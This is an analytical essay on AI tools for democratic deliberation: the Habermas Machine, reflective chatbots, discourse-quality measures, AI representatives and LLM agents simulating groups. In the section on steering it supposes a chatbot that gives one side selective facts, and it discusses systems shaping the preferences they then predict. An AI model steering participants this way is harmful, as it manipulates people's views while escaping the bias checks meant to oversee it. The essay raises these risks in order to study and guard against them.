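In a discussion of moral judgment, Habermas (1998) wrote that there is "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action," because people can know what is right and still lack the will to do it. If that is true of people who have argued a question through, it is probably at least as true of people who have only endorsed a paragraph. The designers hope that common ground will lead to collective action, but people may also need to trust that others will do their part.

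Respect is separate from trust. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* distinguishes two claimed benefits of deliberation: changing preferences in ways that resolve an impasse, and treating everyone with respect by talking the issue through. It raises the question of whether people could resolve an impasse faster by agreeing in advance to accept compromises from a demonstrably impartial AI. Perhaps they could, but someone whose view appears in the final statement may still feel that nobody on the other side took the trouble to answer them.

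### Can reading a synthesis replace hearing reasons?

People can at least learn what others think and why from a good synthesis. They may even learn this better than they would from a conversation, because a synthesis can organize scattered points and omit repetition and irritating remarks. Groups in the experiments converged after reading group statements but not after reading one another's opinions. The way people encounter views may therefore matter, although people can converge without understanding one another.

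People can also test their own views against a synthesis by privately trying to answer a good objection in it. But this works only if the objection appears at full strength, and the machine's selection step probably makes that less likely, because the majority is likely to give a low rank to a draft that includes the most uncomfortable argument against its position. The prototype's winning statement on smoking at home, for example, left out the danger to children. A synthesis designed for reflection would present each side with the arguments it finds hardest to answer, and people might well endorse it less.

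Even an accurate synthesis loses some information. When a participant says "I couldn't afford that fine," the group learns that the policy would hurt one of its members. If the synthesis rewords this as "Some of us worry about people on low incomes," much the same concern remains, but readers can't tell whether anyone in the group is in that position or ask what the fine would mean for them.

Someone reading a synthesis can also skip an objection they can't answer, but in a conversation the person who raised it can ask again.

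## Adding steps meant to make participants reflect

A chatbot could also press people to answer an objection. Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, suggest something close to this in their 2026 paper. They acknowledge that even a fair process can fail if the discussion is poor or ill-informed, and they propose several ways AI could help participants think. The paper reports no experiments on these ideas, but other researchers have tested some similar ones.

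### Where a reflective step could go

The most obvious time to add a reflection step is before participants write their opinions. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly hears from a range of experts, and organizers of deliberative polls, which survey people before and after a structured discussion, give everyone the same balanced briefing. Tessler and colleagues suggest that participants could also question an AI "expert on tap," which would draw on vetted documents or search the web. It could explain the topic, help people test their assumptions and correct misinformation. An AI coach could also ask clarifying questions and help people put their views into words, so that articulate people have less of an advantage.

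An expert would give participants new information, such as what happened to turnout in countries with compulsory voting. A coach would help them examine their own views without adding information. For example, someone asked whether they would still object to compulsory voting if there were no fine may discover that they mind the fine and not the obligation.

Clarifying questions would also suit the critique round. Tessler and colleagues suggest using them to probe disagreements, which could turn a vague complaint into a specific one. For factual disputes, they propose a "side-deliberation" modeled on Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. Participants could challenge a claim, and an AI would help them find sources or combine several objections into one note. A process like the machine's own election would then decide which notes had enough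 support to show the whole group. Selecting notes this way seems risky, because a correction that contradicts what most of the group believes could easily lose.

Tessler and colleagues propose nothing specifically for use just before the final vote, though the notes could appear then. The system could also show participants the best objection to the statement they prefer and ask them to reply. Participants know more about the group's views at this stage than at the start, but if they change their minds, they can only choose differently between two finished statements. An earlier step can change their opinions and critiques, and therefore the statements themselves.

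Participants could also try to write a compromise themselves before reading the machine's. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that lets students practice finding consensus among AI personas. Students who used the full tool reported more "deliberating within" and wrote better consensus statements than those who used a control version. The control students matched the others' predicted support by revising their statements repeatedly, but their statements were still of lower quality. A reflective step could therefore improve a statement without making it more popular, and researchers who measured only endorsement would think the step had failed.

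There is also evidence that AI can help during a live discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to pick the best of several candidates, and some relevant facts were known only to individual members. Groups with an AI facilitator chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without one. But that task had a right answer, unlike most political questions. A group statement can already pass one member's knowledge on to the others if that member thought to write it down.

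#### The risk of steering people

Tessler and colleagues warn that trying to improve a deliberation can easily become "cooking the books" if it silences minority views or takes decisions out of people's hands. They think one-on-one coaching carries extra risks of manipulation because it builds rapport.

Steering at this stage could be hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot tells opponents of compulsory voting about its effect on turnout, but doesn't tell supporters how fines affect people on low incomes. The group's opinions would lean toward compulsory voting before the machine received them. The researchers' test for bias compares the statements with the group's opinions, so it would miss the steering if the statements represented those opinions accurately.

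Participants may not notice bias in an AI that agrees with them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although both were equally biased. The agreeable chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The paper recommends making AI help optional, offering several suggestions instead of one, and making it somewhat harder to simply accept a ready-made conclusion.

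### An experiment on AI-guided reflection

The best evidence on a questioning chatbot comes from *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, the experiment that also compared private writing with an unrelated video. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT published it in October 2026. It involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some recipients of Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work or study, or letting police use live facial recognition in public places. They rated their agreement with the policy and then spent seven minutes in one of three conditions:

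- **AI-guided reflection:** they discussed their view with a chatbot.
- **Unassisted reflection:** they wrote about their view on their own.
- **No reflection:** they watched an unrelated video.

They then joined two other people from the same condition for a ten-minute text discussion, without any AI.

The chatbot covered the same ground as the writing exercise, but it could respond to what participants wrote, for example by asking how a policy would work in practice. Its instructions limited it to two or three sentences at a time and barred it from persuading, praising or criticizing. It could raise a competing consideration, but not a series of objections. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested a search they could do themselves.

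#### Measuring the quality of a discussion

The main outcome was the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed in 2003 to study parliamentary debates. It draws on Habermas's own theory of how people should argue. A language model scored each relevant message on seven aspects:

| Aspect | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others said | Responds to or builds on it |
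| Level of justification | Gives no reason | Gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests | Appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups | Only negative about those affected | Says something positive about them |
| Respect for demands | Only negative about others' proposals | Says something positive about them |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them |
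| Constructive politics | Sticks to a position | Offers a compromise on the issue |

Justification is scored from 0 to 3. "We shouldn't fine non-voters" would score 0. Adding "because some people are poor" would raise the score to 1, since it gives a reason without explaining the connection. "A fine that a rich person wouldn't notice could cost a poor person a week's food, so it punishes people unequally" would score 2, and a second complete reason would raise the score to 3. The model added up the seven scores for each message, and a group's score was the average of its messages' totals.

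#### What the chatbot changed

The groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions than either of the others:

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot vs. video | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.39) | 0.31 |
| Chatbot vs. writing alone | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.37) | 0.27 |
| Writing alone vs. video | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.19) | 0.05 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A d of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The gain is modest, at about a quarter of a point. For comparison, four participants whose messages the paper quotes had average scores between 3.80 and 7.40.

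Which aspects improved is less clear. The chatbot groups gave better justifications than the groups that wrote alone (d = 0.27), but with so many comparisons, that result could be due to chance. No single aspect differed detectably between the chatbot and video groups.

The gain appeared in the 303 groups whose members started on opposite sides (d = 0.38 compared with the video) but not in the 88 groups without opposing views. But the second set of groups was small, and its confidence interval is wide enough to include the gain in the first. If the gain does depend on disagreement, most Habermas Machine rounds would meet that condition, since about three-quarters of the rounds in its main experiments began with disagreement.

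Before the discussion, participants who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for people on the other side (d = 0.15) and a better understanding of their reasons (d = 0.17) than those who had written alone. They also reported a better understanding than participants in the video condition, but their empathy was not detectably different. The effects are small, and the measures are self-reported. After the discussion, most differences between conditions had faded, although chatbot users still reported more empathy than those who had written alone.

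The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the average change was similar in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues suspect that the chatbot led people to simulate a deliberation in their heads and get some of the benefits of deliberating early.

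One pair of participants shows how ratings alone can miss reflection. Both strongly opposed police use of facial recognition, mainly over privacy and consent. The one who wrote alone then contributed short, one-sided anecdotes to the discussion. The chatbot asked the other how a supporter might weigh privacy against public safety. That person remained just as opposed, but acknowledged in the discussion that the technology could help find criminals and missing people. A measure like group agreement would record no change in that person. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show what was typical.

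#### Better discussion or better reasoning?

The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. It scored only what people wrote, but talking to the chatbot may have led them to argue in a style that Gemma scores highly. A second Google model's scores for the groups correlated with Gemma's at 0.88, although the paper does not report whether the gains were the same size with those scores. Human raters scored 108 of the messages. Their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 for the total and 0.74 for justification, but at only 0.05 for respect toward groups.

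Even accurate scores would have limits. Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that measures like this one "capture how agents talk, not whether they reason together." Someone could learn to acknowledge the other side politely without taking its arguments seriously. Flechtner recommends also using the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares people's reasons with their conclusions.

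To calculate the index, researchers have participants rate 20 to 40 considerations and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, they calculate one correlation between the two sets of ratings and another between the two rankings. If the correlations are 0.6 and 0.2, the gap is 0.4, and the pair's index is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The index is 1 whenever the two correlations are equal, even if both are −0.6, so two people who disagree about nearly everything can get a perfect score if they disagree as much about policies as about considerations. The self-reflection experiment did not use this index, but a version of it could fit into the surveys at the start and end of a Habermas Machine session.

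#### What this means for the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine experiments could not show whether any step made people reflect, because everyone in the main experiments followed the same procedure and the researchers mostly measured endorsement and positions. In the self-reflection experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to a reflective step, gave the other conditions the same time, and judged the result by what people later wrote in their own words. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a procedure can improve how people argue. It also suggests that telling participants to reflect is not enough, since writing alone had no detectable effect on the discussions.

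But the experiment did not test the Habermas Machine. Participants did not write opinions for a group statement, critique one or vote, and the index scored live discussions, which the machine's sessions don't have. Every condition included a briefing, so the results don't show the effect of information alone. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, which proposed an "AI reflector," discusses both eliciting people's reflective thoughts and synthesizing them, but the experiment covered only eliciting them. The researchers also did not follow participants after the session or test their knowledge.

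A Habermas Machine session has no discussion among participants, which could make adding a chatbot either more or less useful. In the experiment, discussion let the other participants catch up with the chatbot users on most measures. Without it, a chatbot might prompt reflection that participants would otherwise never do. But they could present their better arguments only to the machine.

The results on steering are reassuring but limited. Positions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, and most users thought the chatbot was neutral. The first result is more useful because people readily see an agreeable chatbot as unbiased. But it covers only three policies and a chatbot with strict instructions, and Li and colleagues say a carefully designed chatbot could still subtly influence people.

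Testing the same step in the machine would be fairly easy. Groups could spend seven minutes with the chatbot, a writing exercise or a video before they wrote their opinions. Human judges could then score the justifications in those opinions and in the later critiques. The main drawback would be the added seven minutes, which is nearly half the length of a normal round.

### Reflecting before the system learns a preference

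Talking with participants before they write their opinions could also improve aggregation by giving the reward model more information. The closest example is a system that Blair and colleagues built at the University of Waterloo. It talks with people about how a farming character or a self-driving car should behave, then predicts their judgments of new cases. In the farming study, its balanced accuracy (a measure on which guessing scores 50%) was 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In the driving study, the accuracies were 65% and 53%, but that gain is much less certain because only nine people took part.

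The dialogue seems to have changed what people thought as well as how they explained it. In the farming study, many participants started with a simple rule for respectful behavior, such as staying in one's own orchard. After seeing difficult examples and the system's suggestions, several added to their definitions. A third of the participants went back to explain their judgments again, a step intended for people whose view had changed. By the end, the group had used 12 criteria, and only two people had used the same set.

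This makes the accuracy gain harder to interpret. Participants judged the test cases after the dialogue, so a system without access to it had to predict their new views from their earlier explanations. The full system may have done better partly because it had a record of how they had changed their minds. It had also suggested some of the criteria. A chatbot that suggests what people might care about and then learns from their replies could be predicting preferences it helped create, which is close to the manipulation that Tessler and colleagues worry about.

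Reflective dialogue was not always the best method. In the driving study, where people agreed more, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's judgments reached 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the dialogue system. In the farming study, their accuracy was only 59%. Dialogue seems most useful when people differ a lot and have given few examples, as is usually the case in a Habermas Machine session. But the conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average, longer than a whole round with the machine.

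*Deliberative Machines*, a University of Waterloo thesis, covers both this dialogue system and a method for writing fair consensus statements. It presents them as separate contributions, but together they suggest a design in which people reflect first and a system then combines their considered views.

### Designs that remove the participant

Some designers are instead trying to save the time that reflection takes. On the web platform Habermolt, an AI representative interviews its user, keeps a written memory of their views and can join deliberations without them. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other representatives have proposed. Habermolt uses the Schulze method to pick the winner from these rankings. Users can inspect and correct anything done in their name.

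The representatives seem to lose some of the differences between their users. *Habermolt* measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that representatives wrote from memory scored 0.745 on average, while those written after an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is." Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, but it suggests that asking people about the topic itself brings out views that a general profile misses.

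Users could fix these problems, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. When someone makes a change, the platform can't distinguish a correction of the representative's mistake from a change of mind. The paper leaves open whether this kind of deliberation can change the people it represents. Someone might reconsider a view after reading the winning statement, but the process doesn't require them to read it.

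Researchers could also test a new reflective step cheaply by using language models in place of participants, but *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on the results. The study used records of 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's original answer, then had the agents discuss the puzzle.

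The agents agreed far more often than the people had. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for agents in a standard chat mode and 95.6% for agents in a reasoning mode. Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, nearly all the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

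The error may go the other way on political questions. Shao also replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents changed their opinions less than the 20 students had. Twenty students are too few to support a firm conclusion, but Flechtner reports something similar from 1,980 simulated discussions of topics from real citizens' assemblies. The language models' contributions were about as good as those of human participants by the standards of discourse quality. But the models' views were only about a third as diverse at the start, and they moved further apart during the discussion, while people's views usually move closer together.
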